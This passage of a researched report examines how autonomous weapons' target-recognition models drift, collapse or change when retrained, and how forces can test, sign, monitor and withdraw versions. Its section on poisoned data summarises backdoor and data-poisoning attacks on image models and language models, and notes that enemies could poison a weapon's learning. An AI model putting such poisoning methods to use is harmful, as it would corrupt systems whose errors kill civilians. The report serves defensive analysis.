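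Newer methods still have the problem. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compared more than a dozen, including RoTTA, which scored 29.1% on a shorter test where the unadapted model scored 18.0%. On a longer test that was easier on average, RoTTA scored 2.3% and the unadapted model scored 33.9%. A developer who ran only the shorter test would have concluded that RoTTA improved the model.

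RoTTA belongs to a family of methods that try to steady the learning by keeping two copies of the model. A "teacher" labels the images and a "student" learns from the labels. After each step, the software moves the teacher slightly towards the student:

teacher(n) = β × teacher(n−1) + (1 − β) × student(n),

with β (beta) typically 0.999. The original parameters' direct share in the teacher is βⁿ, which is about 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of what the student has learned from the teacher's own labels.

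*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens if the teacher never changes. The table gives average accuracy for one of its learning rules.

| | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | Gradually changing stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Teacher follows student | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
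| Teacher frozen | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |

A frozen teacher still makes mistakes, but they do not grow, because nothing the student learns can affect the labels. Freezing the teacher also slows adaptation. It cut the accuracy of CoTTA, an established method that had done unusually well on the 20 passes, from 52.8% to 35.4%. It is uncertain whether CoTTA's higher accuracy with an updating teacher would have lasted. In another test, a teacher that updated very slowly beat the frozen one over 20 passes but fell far behind it over 100.

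Sójka and colleagues also measured the share of images that the original model had labelled correctly but the adapted model got wrong. This share grew over time in most experiments with a moving teacher and stayed level with a frozen one. For a weapon, such reversals may matter more than average accuracy, because they include things that the weapon correctly rejected in testing but now wrongly matches to its target profile.

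A weapon may also have to learn from very few images at a time. AdaContrast, another established method, averaged 18.8% over 20 passes with 64 images per step and 2.3% with 10. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026) describes learning from single images as especially prone to collapse, because each update takes effect immediately and lasts until a recovery rule undoes it.

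The most obvious recovery rule is to reset the weapon to a version that people have approved. But *RDumb++* (2026) points out that resets on a fixed schedule may discard useful learning or come after the model has already collapsed. Lim and colleagues instead reset part of the model when its answers become unusually concentrated on a few classes. On the hardest streams, this method still classified only 22.2% of images correctly, compared with 15.4% for fixed resets and 1.3% for no adaptation.

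Concentrated answers are also an ambiguous warning, because a model that labels nearly everything as a tank may have collapsed or may be correctly labeling a column of tanks. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that software can't distinguish these cases without true labels, but they found that unnecessary resets did little harm in their tests.

None of these experiments involved a weapon. They used everyday photographs, mostly with artificial corruptions, and measured accuracy over many classes rather than false matches with a target profile. The longest streams would also outlast most missions, since a camera taking ten pictures a second would need almost nine days to collect 7.5 million. A missile that flies for twenty minutes may land well before its model collapses, but the model could collapse during use if the weapon waits for weeks or carries what it has learned from one mission to the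 next. Drift can do harm much sooner than collapse, as the truck example shows. If a weapon's model does collapse, the weapon might strike nothing or every vehicle it meets, depending on which class comes to dominate the model's predictions.

### Whether the weapon can tell that learning has helped

One possible safeguard is to let the weapon adapt only when adapting will improve its accuracy. Jhawar and Wang (2026) show in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* that the data may not contain the information needed to tell whether it will.

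Their argument works with the averages used above. Suppose that half of the vehicles in an area are armour and half civilian, so that the average of all readings is 7, the same as the threshold. The weapon then finds that the overall average has dropped to 6. There are at least two possible reasons:

- Cold weather has lowered every reading by 1. The midpoint between the classes is now 6, and the weapon should lower its threshold to 6.
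- The readings are unaffected, but two thirds of the vehicles are now civilian, which also gives an average of (2 × 4 + 10) / 3 = 6. The weapon should leave the threshold alone or raise it, since a borderline reading is now more likely to come from a civilian vehicle.

A weapon that lowers its threshold whenever the average drops will be right to do so in the first case, but in the second it will become less discriminating because more civilians are present.

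A weapon with more information than the average might be able to tell these two cases apart. The full set of readings, for example, would show whether the two clusters had moved or only changed in size. But Jhawar and Wang prove more generally that if two equally likely situations produce exactly the same evidence and call for different actions, any rule based on that evidence will give the wrong action at least half the time. Neither more data of the same kind nor a more powerful model can lower that minimum.

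They also find that small shifts aren't worth correcting, because an average taken from few vehicles is uncertain. In their model, adapting helps only when the shift exceeds roughly √(μ² + σ²)/√n, where μ (mu) is half the distance between the class averages, σ (sigma) is the spread of readings within a class, and n is the number of vehicles seen. With μ = 3 and σ = 1, a weapon that has seen 10 vehicles should adapt only if the readings have shifted by more than about 1. After 100 vehicles, the threshold is about 0.3.

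### Whether weapons in service learn their targets

There is no public evidence that any weapon in service learns its targets during use. In the August 2019 paper for Article 36, Moyes describes existing weapons as comparing sensor data with a profile that people encoded beforehand. Mines and the Harpy both work this way. Moyes treats profiles built inside the weapon as something for the future.

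This does not prove that no such weapon exists. The 2019 paper is old for such a fast-moving field, and manufacturers and armed forces rarely publish how their recognition software works. An observer also couldn't tell from watching a strike whether the weapon's model was still learning, because a frozen model might hit the same vehicle.

Statements that a weapon "learns from combat" may only mean that engineers use recordings from past missions to prepare the next version. Tracking can also be mistaken for a change in the profile. A guided missile may update its picture of a vehicle as it gets closer, but if an operator chose that vehicle, the missile is following one object and has not changed what counts as a target.

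### The military case and its cost

The argument for on-board learning rests on the weakness of frozen profiles. If jamming cuts a weapon off, nobody can send it a new version or respond to its queries, so it must rely on a model that may be performing badly, as Shaya's did on unfamiliar ground. Enemies also change how their vehicles look, and a force may lose many engagements while it waits for its engineers to respond.

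Self-labelling copes poorly with sudden changes, however. Suppose new camouflage lowers a tank's reading from 10 to 6.8. The weapon labels the tank as civilian, so the armour average doesn't move towards it and the weapon keeps missing such tanks. Self-labelling works best when appearance changes gradually enough for most labels to stay correct. Labelled pictures of the new camouflage would help, as they did for Stein and colleagues, but engineers would have to add them between missions. A second sensor could supply better labels in flight. For example, a radar receiver might pick up a military signal from a vehicle that the camera had labelled as civilian, though this would help only with targets that transmit.

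The loss of predictability is a serious problem even from a purely military point of view. A hundred identical munitions that take different routes will meet different vehicles and may end up with a hundred different profiles. The detection and false-match rates that testers measured before launch may no longer hold for any of them. A commander can't easily compensate by restricting the place and time of use, because each profile's weaknesses depend on what the munition passes on the way. A profile may also change to include vehicles from the commander's own side. An enemy who worked out the learning rule could alter the profile by deliberately sending trucks past the munition, a form of data poisoning.

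Designers could keep some of the benefit of on-board learning by letting it narrow the profile but not widen it. The weapon would strike only if a reading matched both the current profile and the one approved before launch. In the example, it would still hold fire at 6.5 after the ten trucks, because 6.5 is below the original threshold of 7. Learning could then remove false matches, but the weapon would never learn to recognise the newly camouflaged tank, which is the main reason for wanting it to learn. Because the rule limits readings rather than objects, a civilian lorry that reads 7.5 on a hot day could still match both profiles.

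## How updates between missions change a profile

Unlike on-board learning, an update gives people time to label pictures of a newly camouflaged tank and to test the new version before anyone launches the weapon. But retraining can change how the weapon responds to any object, and most of the people who shape the new version will never meet the commander who uses it.

### From combat footage to the weapon

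Ukraine has published an unusual amount about how it does this. Its Ministry of Defence runs Avengers Labs, a platform where companies train drone software on footage from the war. According to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the platform holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. Most come from DELTA, the system Ukrainian units use to share video and enemy positions. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report based on dozens of interviews, describes how the ministry's team built the dataset.

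Suppose drone crews notice that their software misses tanks under a new kind of net. Drones record far more footage than people can label, so someone first has to select what to use for retraining. The ministry adds data that it considers useful in combat. That clearly includes pictures of the netted tanks, but it may exclude pictures of farmers' lorries, which the model needs to learn what to reject. Software can also bias the selection. CSIS reports that DELTA's video service uses AI to rank live streams and gives low priority to those over fairly empty fields. If the team took its training footage from the top of that ranking, it might leave out the tanks that the current model misses.

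Labellers then mark what each frame shows. The ministry had too few staff for this, so volunteers and private companies helped, following common guidelines. Software also proposes labels, and a person who accepts a wrong one passes the old model's mistake on to the new model, much as self-labelling does in flight. Some labels involve a judgement about what people may attack. If a labeller marks a pickup carrying soldiers as a military vehicle, the next version may match a farmer's pickup too.

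Engineers rarely train a model from scratch. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that most of the software that guides Ukrainian drones on their final approach derives from free, open-source models. Developers retrained these on classified combat data, often for one sector of the front and one type of drone. When retraining a model, developers decide how much old data to mix with the new, when to stop training and where to set the threshold.

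The new version is then tested on a validation set, kept by the ministry's team, that does not overlap with the training data. For a given tank, the set might include images with other colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets. The developer then decides whether the version is good enough to release.

Finally, developers often compress the model to fit the weapon's small computer, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. One way is to round the model's parameters. Rounding slightly changes the scores and can push a borderline reading across the threshold, so testers need to repeat their tests on the compressed version. A technician can load the model by hand or send it over a network. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound, receives new models remotely.

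The table shows who decides at each stage. The last column is an inference from this division of work, because published accounts focus on developers.

| Stage | Who decides | Would the commander learn of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting footage | The data team, and companies that request certain kinds of footage | Probably not |
| Labelling | Analysts, volunteers and contractors | Probably not |
| Retraining | The developer's engineers | Perhaps the purpose, such as "better against nets" |
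| Testing and release | The developer, sometimes with the armed forces | Overall results, if someone passes them on |
| Compressing and loading | Engineers and the unit's technicians | Perhaps a version number |

A commander given only the version number and the note about nets would know why engineers had changed the model, but not what else now matched the target profile.

### A new model, a new library entry or a new threshold

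People use the word "update" for changes whose effects are easy to foresee and for changes whose effects are not.

Changing only the threshold τ is the easiest case. Every reading keeps its score, so lowering τ can only add readings to the profile and raising it can only remove them. If a developer lowers τ from 0.6 to 0.5, the update adds exactly the readings that score at least 0.5 but less than 0.6. The developer can find examples by searching the scores saved from earlier tests.

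If engineers add a radar signature to the library of a weapon like the Harpy, the weapon will attack emitters that match the new signature and treat all others as before. People can check in advance whether any civilian or friendly radar resembles the new signature.

For a weapon that uses a camera, the nearest equivalent is changing which of the model's existing classes count as targets. CSIS describes a Ukrainian targeting module, ZIR, that recognises civilian cars, minivans and lorries as well as tanks and artillery. Suppose someone sets a similar module to attack lorries as well as tanks, and an object's score is the sum of its values for the target classes. An object with 0.3 for "tank", 0.3 for "lorry" and 0.4 for "minivan" used to score 0.3 and now scores 0.6. If τ is 0.5, the object is now a target, even though "minivan" still has the highest value.

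Retraining a model changes its parameters θ, so any reading's score can rise or fall, including the scores of objects unrelated to the reason for the update. A phrase like "adding a target type" is therefore ambiguous. Adding an entry to a radar library doesn't change the other entries, but adding a class to a neural network normally requires retraining, which can affect all the other classes.

### Equal accuracy with different errors

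Suppose testers run an old and a new version on the same 1,000 images. Each version gets 50 wrong, so both are 95% accurate, but they share only 20 of those errors.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 30 old errors and makes 30 new ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the new ones negative flips and defines their rate as

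NFR = (images the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all images).

Here the rate is 30/1,000, or 3%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), a study of language software, divides this rate by the new version's error rate to find the share of errors the update caused. In the example, the share is 3% / 5% = 60%.

The change in overall accuracy depends only on the difference between the number of errors corrected and the number introduced. Suppose the old and new versions each get 50 of 1,000 test images wrong. There could be no negative flips (images that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) if both fail on the same images, or 50 if they fail on entirely different ones. If the errors were statistically independent, testers should expect about 0.05 × 950 = 47.5 negative flips. New errors can also go unnoticed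 when overall accuracy improves. If the new version got only 40 images wrong, including 15 that the old version also got wrong, it would still fail on 25 images that the old version got right.

The type of error may matter more than the number of errors. Suppose half of the 1,000 images show enemy armour and half show civilian vehicles. The old version misses 40 armoured vehicles and wrongly matches 10 civilian ones, while the new version misses 20 and wrongly matches 30. Both versions are 95% accurate, but the false-match rate has risen from 2% to 6%. In an area with 2,000 civilian vehicles, the commander should now expect 120 false matches instead of 40.

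Testers would notice this if they reported the detection rate and the false-match rate separately. But both rates can stay the same while the profile changes. Suppose the old version matches 2% of civilian vehicles, nearly all of them white vans, and the new version also matches 2%, nearly all of them green lorries. A commander who learned to keep the weapon away from roads that white vans use would now be taking the wrong precaution.

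### Why new errors appear and how developers can reduce them

More training data does not prevent negative flips. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) measures them between a model and a successor trained on more examples. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high rate of negative flips from the most straightforward way to update a model, which is to start again from the original general-purpose model and train it on the old and new data together.

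Changing a model's design can have a similar effect even when the data stay the same. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a new network with a lower overall error may still fail on examples that the old one got right. It also describes how a new model may classify an image correctly but misclassify it after a small deliberate alteration that the old model handled correctly. Testers who used only unaltered images would miss this regression.

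A strict threshold protects only partly, because some images that the old model classified correctly and confidently also flip. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) attributes some of these cases to spurious correlations, such as the link between vehicle and ground that Shaya found in MSTAR. It also examines the margin, the gap between the value for the correct class and the values for the others. When the margin is small, a slight shift in the boundary between classes is enough to change the answer. The paper's method tries to preserve the margins of the classes the model already knew.

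*Positive-Congruent Training* describes a retraining method in which the new model learns to imitate the old one, with extra weight on examples that the old one got right. This discourages new errors without requiring the new model to copy the old model's mistakes.

Weight interpolation is simpler. Engineers train the new model as usual and then mix its parameters with the old ones:

θ(mixed) = α θ(old) + (1 − α) θ(new).

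Setting α (alpha) to 0 gives the new model, and setting it to 1 gives the old one. The researchers found values in between that reduced negative flips while keeping the new model's accuracy. Both models start from the same general-purpose model, which helps keep their parameters compatible. The mixture is a single network the same size as either model, so it would need no more computing power on a drone.

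Mixing moves the parameters back towards the old model, so it may undo part of the improvement the update was meant to make, such as recognising tanks under nets that the old model missed. The basic measure of negative flips also gives a missed tank and a wrongly matched bus the same weight. Even if one of these methods reduced the 30 new errors to 10, someone would still have to find out what those 10 were.

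### How often armed forces retrain their models

Ukraine's developers retrain often because the enemy keeps changing how its equipment looks. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, Russian forces repainted their aircraft and laid tyres on them. A researcher at the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that this might confuse recognition software. Changes in the fighting can also make a model obsolete. The ministry's team trained its first models on footage from fixed roadside cameras, and those models became less useful once Russian forces left northern Ukraine and stopped moving freely along the roads.

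CSIS reports frequent retraining on new data but gives no typical interval between versions for drones. The team behind Zvook, a system that warns of attacks, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone, then retrains the model and upgrades every station. Zvook does not strike anything, so its errors have different consequences from those of a weapon.

The clearest figures from the United States come from a company selling the software, Domino. It is a contractor on Project AMMO, which updates the software that helps Navy underwater drones find mines. Domino claims in *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* that the project cut retraining from 12 months to 6 days and deployment to the drones from 6 months to 6 days. At the claimed speed, engineers could retrain a model five times during a month-long review. Verdict reports that five companies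 on the project are moving to production contracts.

It is harder to establish whether frequent retraining has made the models good. The Ukrainian ministry claims that software trained on the Avengers dataset analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of the enemy targets in them. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that, in battlefield tests, drones with AI regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, says its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. A commander cannot learn from company or ministry figures of this kind how often the software matches something civilian.

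Not every model trained on this footage becomes the target profile of an autonomous weapon. The ministry describes two common uses. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself over the last part of the flight. In the other, a drone enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The second could be an autonomous weapon, depending on what that logic allows. CSIS wrote in 2025 that people still made the decisions to attack, and developers later told Euromaidan Press that it was still hard to build reliable systems that could search, choose and strike without supervision.

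Other countries are gaining access to the same data. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Britain is inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. A defence source told Janes that Britain was considering using the data for target identification, among other purposes. Ukraine anonymises the footage and delays its release to protect its troops. Because of the delay, a model trained on the platform may lag behind the latest changes at the front.

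### Who approves a new version

In Ukraine, manufacturers bear much of the responsibility. On 2 March 2026 the government changed the rules for codification, its procedure for registering military products for supply. According to *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*, by the Ukrainian law firm Sayenko Kharenko, makers of tactical drones now issue their own quality certificate and are responsible for the product's declared parameters, safety and technical condition. The forces can buy such drones without additional state oversight, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. Manufacturers also approve their own technical specifications.

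Another procedure, adopted on 10 April, allows the ministry to buy new or upgraded products and send them to units for combat trials. According to Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, the trial report assesses whether the product has its declared characteristics, whether it helps with a problem the forces face, and whether wider use is feasible. If the manufacturer declared only a detection rate, the product could do well on all three without anyone having measured false matches.

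These accounts describe the approval of products but mention no separate approval for a retrained model in a drone the forces already own. A major upgrade might go through the new trial procedure, but a weekly change to the parameters may need only the developer's decision. Units might still run their own checks, but these accounts would not show them.

The United States has a review by more senior officials, but how it applies to retraining has been unclear. Before the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* urged it to define how the review should handle retrained models. The rewrite of the directive that the president ordered in June 2026 may settle this. *Arize Ai*, a catalogue entry from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, lists what the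 office wants from Project AMMO's software: monitoring, rapid retraining, adaptation to the drone's hardware, validation and redeployment. The entry does not name the official who decides whether a version has passed.

The British arrangement that Livingstone describes concerns access to data and does not specify who would approve a model for use. Whether a new version needs a new legal review is a separate question from who releases it.

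### Poisoned data and tampered software

An enemy that can influence the training data may be able to choose some of the new version's errors. Such data poisoning can lower the model's overall accuracy or create a backdoor, a hidden response to a feature the attacker has chosen. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until that feature appears, so a test without the feature may not detect the backdoor.

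Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed this in *BadNets* with a model that recognised American road signs. They altered part of its training data so that it mistook a stop sign with a small sticker for a speed-limit sign more than 90% of the time, while its performance on ordinary signs remained close to normal. They then retrained the model to recognise Swedish signs. The backdoor survived, and accuracy fell by about 25% on average when the sticker was present. Developers who start from a model that someone else trained, as many in Ukraine do, may therefore not remove an existing fault by retraining the model on trustworthy footage.

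An attacker may be able to make a model misclassify an image without corrupting any labels. In *Poison Frogs!* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues added correctly labelled images to the training data after altering them in ways a person would hardly notice, so checking the labels would not have revealed the attack. One such image could make the model misclassify a particular picture of their choice when they retrained only the last part of an existing network, but they needed about 50 when they retrained the whole network.

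A large dataset may also offer less protection than its size suggests. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor into language models of every size they tested, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If image models behaved the same way, which the experiment did not test, adding millions of clean frames would not stop a small number of poisoned ones from working.

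All three experiments gave the attacker access to the training data, and none involved a weapon. A wartime enemy has to get its material past the people who select and label footage, but it controls what its own side shows to passing drones. CSIS reports that both armies use decoys such as inflatable tanks. If labellers mistake these for real tanks, the next version will learn to match the decoys.

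Ukraine screens the companies that use Avengers Labs for links to Russia and does not let them download the footage. These rules mainly prevent leaks and do less to protect against bad examples already in the dataset. According to CSIS, some developers also train on material from outside the platform, including footage from social media. Private collections are another source, and UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation* describes one that is open to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and other NATO-allied countries. Each collection has its own staff and checks, and a developer who combines several may not know how carefully each staff screened its footage.

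An enemy could also interfere with the software on its way to the weapon, for example by replacing the released model with another. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons included cyber attacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the possible causes of failure, as FAS reported at the time. A digital signature would let a technician detect that someone had replaced the file, but it would not reveal a backdoor in a model that the developer had signed in good faith.

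## How a changed profile can be tested, approved and withdrawn

Armed forces can apply several safeguards to a new version of a profile before and after it reaches a weapon. Each catches certain faults, and the time it takes matters to a force that retrains its models every week.

### Freezing and signing a version

Freezing the parameters prevents on-board learning and the drift it causes, but the weapon can still strike different things when conditions change. Freezing adds no delay to a release, but the weapon keeps its weaknesses until the next update. Makers of medical AI also generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising such software once it is in use.

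A freeze has to cover everything that affects the result, including the threshold τ, the list of target classes and the software that prepares each image. If the weapon recalculates a brightness correction in flight, a lorry's score may change even though the model's parameters stay the same.

Technicians can check that a frozen model has not changed by using a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing anything in the file changes the hash. If the developer signs the hash and the weapon checks it before launch, the check catches a wrong or altered file within seconds. A second check after a mission would show whether the weapon had changed its stored model. But a matching hash is not evidence that the version performs well. A withdrawn version also keeps its valid signature, so the weapon needs a current list of withdrawn versions.

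The hash is useful only if people can look up what it refers to. The US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 on testing AI-enabled systems (DoD, 2024) requires test plans to state when and how often developers train a model, and to track changes by numbering versions of both data and models. A good record would also link each hash to its test results and to the person who approved the profile. A commander could then confirm that the profile on the weapon is the one whose false-match rate the testers measured.

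### Regression tests

In a regression test, testers repeat earlier tests on the new version. They can quickly run the old and new versions on the same images, and people need to examine only those where the two versions give different results. In the earlier example of two equally accurate versions, that is 60 of the 1,000 images.

The test misses anything that is not in the test set. Testers could choose better images if they knew where an update was likely to cause errors, but the evidence from language models is mixed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single signal predicts which correct answers an update will break. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) were better able to predict which answers would change, for better or worse. For medical and legal updates, the best clue was that the old model had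 scored its answer only slightly above the alternatives. The update's stated purpose predicted changes about as well as guessing. Likewise, a note such as "better against nets" may not help testers find what else has changed.

Developers may also tune a model to the tests, so DoD's manual requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the developers' data and is never shown to the developers. The set must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and it should grow over time.

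### How many tests are enough

Suppose testers show a new version n civilian vehicles and it matches none of them. If the true false-match rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After testing the profile on 600 vehicles without a false match, testers can therefore conclude that the false-match rate is below about 0.5%. The table gives the approximate number of vehicles they need for three limits on that rate.

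| False-match rate to rule out | Vehicles needed with no false match | Vehicles needed with one false match | Vehicles a year for weekly updates, with no false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 240 | 7,800 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 31,200 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 156,000 |

Good versions often fail such a test. A version with a true false-match rate of 0.1%, one-fifth of a 0.5% limit, has only a 55% chance of getting through 600 vehicles without a false match. If testers allow one false match in 950 vehicles, its chance of passing rises to about 75%, but they need 350 more vehicles.

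The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, so 600 pictures of one lorry count as little more than one case. A team that updates its model every week would have to find 600 different civilian vehicles in suitable conditions, with reliable labels, for each update. Even then, some bad versions would pass. If every weekly version had a true rate of 0.5%, each would have a 5% chance of passing, and there would be a 93% chance that at least one passed during the year.

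Reusing the same 600 vehicles to test each new version weakens the evidence. Suppose a version wrongly matches six of them and engineers retrain it with similar pictures. The next version may pass because it has learned about those six vehicles, even though its rate of wrong matches on other vehicles has hardly changed. Picking the best of several candidates causes a similar problem. If a team tests four bad candidates on the same vehicles, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes may be as high as 20%. Usama and Qadir deal with this by dividing the 5% among the candidates. With four candidates and a 0.5% limit on wrong matches, the test then needs about 875 vehicles instead of 600. Usama and Qadir require fresh data or a much stricter test when the choice of one version affects how developers train the next.

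Testers can also mislead themselves by stopping as soon as the results look good. Usama and Qadir simulated an auditor who recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence bound after every five cases. The auditor wrongly passed 33% of updates whose error rate was exactly at the 2% limit, instead of the intended 5%. A test designed for continuous checking wrongly passed 3.3%. It needed 172 error-free cases to pass an update, compared with a theoretical minimum of 149, so testers can check results as they arrive with few extra cases if they choose the method beforehand.

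The 0.5% limit on the false-match rate applies only to conditions like those of the test, however many vehicles the testers use. Suppose all 600 test vehicles were in open country by day, but a tenth of the vehicles the weapon encounters in use are in a town at dusk. If the false-match rate there is 10%, the overall rate is at least 1%, twice the limit. To establish the 0.5% limit separately for every combination of three kinds of terrain, day or night, and two heights, testers would need 12 sets of 600 vehicles, or 7,200 in total.

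Usama and Qadir give a rule for carrying a bound from one setting to another, and the same mathematics applies to false matches. If no kind of case is more than w times as common in use as it was in the test, the false-match rate in use is at most w times the rate in the test. With w = 4, a bound of 0.5% in the test becomes 2% in use. The rule gives no bound if a kind of case that was absent from the test occurs in use, because no value of w is then large enough.

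Testers of aircraft or artillery can often test at two speeds or ranges and estimate what happens in between. In a guidebook on testing during development, DoD (2025) warns that this method makes learned systems look more predictable than they are, because their failures may be scattered among the tested conditions instead of at the edges. DoD recommends a separate search for the worst cases, with software that uses each result to choose the next test. Such a search can find a bus that matches the target profile, but it can't establish how common such buses are, because the software chooses cases to cause failures.

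### Staged release

A force can first run the new version in shadow mode, in which it processes live sensor data but does not control the weapon. People then check what it would have struck. This tests the version against current terrain, weather and camouflage, which an older test set may not include.

Suppose the approved version matches 0.5% of civilian vehicles, and an update has raised the rate to 2% without anyone noticing. In a trial on 200 civilian vehicles, the old version would produce one false match on average, and the new version four. A rule that rejects any version with three or more false matches would reject the new version about 76% of the time, and a version as good as the old one about 8% of the time. If drones pass 50 different civilian vehicles a day, the trial takes four days.

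The force could then install the new version on a few armed weapons and use them where few civilians are present, before releasing it more widely. Software companies often let a small group of customers find the remaining faults, but the force may discover a fault in an armed weapon by striking a civilian, so most faults have to be found in shadow mode. A short trial will also miss rare objects, places the drones didn't visit and any backdoor whose trigger didn't appear.

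### Monitoring for unfamiliar inputs

A weapon can carry a monitor that measures how much each sensor reading differs from the training data and makes the weapon hold fire if the difference is too large. Shaya's proposed check on radar viewing angles is a simple example. The methods in DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) include run-time assurance, a broader term for safeguards that operate while a system is in use.

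In the earlier example, the weapon matched 19 armoured vehicles and 10 civilian ones. If a monitor stopped it from firing at 3 of the armoured vehicles and 8 of the civilian ones, 16 and 2 would remain, and the civilian share of matches would fall from 34% to 11%. These rates are invented, and the result depends on false matches looking different from the training data. A monitor would not catch a tractor that closely resembles the armoured vehicles in that data. Monitoring adds no delay before release, but the attacker loses some targets. If the monitor relies on the model's internal features, engineers also have to adjust and retest it after each update.

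A monitor can also look for gradual changes across many readings. But Jhawar and Wang showed that such a change may have several causes that call for different responses. A weapon that can't tell the causes apart can still hold fire or return to base.

Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025), which regulates the safety of military flying, warned that the risks AI adds may be hard to quantify. It said it could not yet prescribe how to resolve them without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system to limit the harm an AI error can do. A weapon could, for example, have a fixed boundary it cannot cross or a limit on the number of strikes, since neither depends on what the model recognises.

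### Logs and return to an earlier version

Logs help people find faults that earlier checks missed. For each object it considers, including those it rejects, the weapon should record the image, the score, the threshold, the monitor's reading and the hash of the version in use. Without records of rejected objects, investigators will learn about wrong strikes but not about missed targets or near misses. A munition that destroys itself on impact has to transmit the record beforehand, which jamming may prevent.

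People also have to look for patterns in the logs. *AEGIS* points out that the American database of medical device incidents doesn't capture gradual decline, because it is not a reportable event. Similarly, a profile that matches slightly more civilian lorries each month might never cause an incident striking enough to start an inquiry.

If the logs show a fault, the force can return to an earlier version. DoD's manual tells testers to support the ability to revert to a prior version or a safer mode. Reverting can be quick if units still hold the old file, but nobody can withdraw the faulty version from a munition already in flight and out of contact. It is sometimes safer not to use the weapon, because the old version brings back its old faults, such as failing to recognize tanks under nets, and its test results may no longer apply if the season or the enemy's equipment has changed.

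It is better to decide before release how serious a fault must be to justify withdrawal, as in the example of three false matches among 200 vehicles, because people who have waited months for an improvement may be slow to give it up.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

If a full review takes a month and developers retrain every week, officials can't review every version in full. They could instead approve a limited range of changes once, along with the tests each new version must pass.

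The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, already allows this. Its current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

- a description of each change that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with pass marks set in advance;
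- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release versions that comply with it without applying again. The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. Failing a preset performance test counts as a deviation from the plan, and a device that deviates may be subject to seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new authorisation. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers tell users what has changed and how well the current version performs.

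Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was updated under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. Sensitivity corresponds to the detection rate of a target profile, and specificity is 1 minus the false-match rate. The developers used a locked test set with no patients from the training data and compared the two versions for separate groups of patients before release.

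Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The study behind that report did not establish why so few had one. Manufacturers can include only changes that they can foresee, which limits the plans, as *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes.

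A plan for a weapon might let developers retrain the model on new pictures of vehicle types already on its target list, but forbid them to lower the threshold or add a target class. The ban on new classes would have a technical reason as well as a legal one, because *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* reports that updates are most likely to turn correct answers into wrong ones when developers add classes. Before release, each version might have to match none of 600 fresh civilian vehicles and detect at least 90% of a fresh set of armoured ones.

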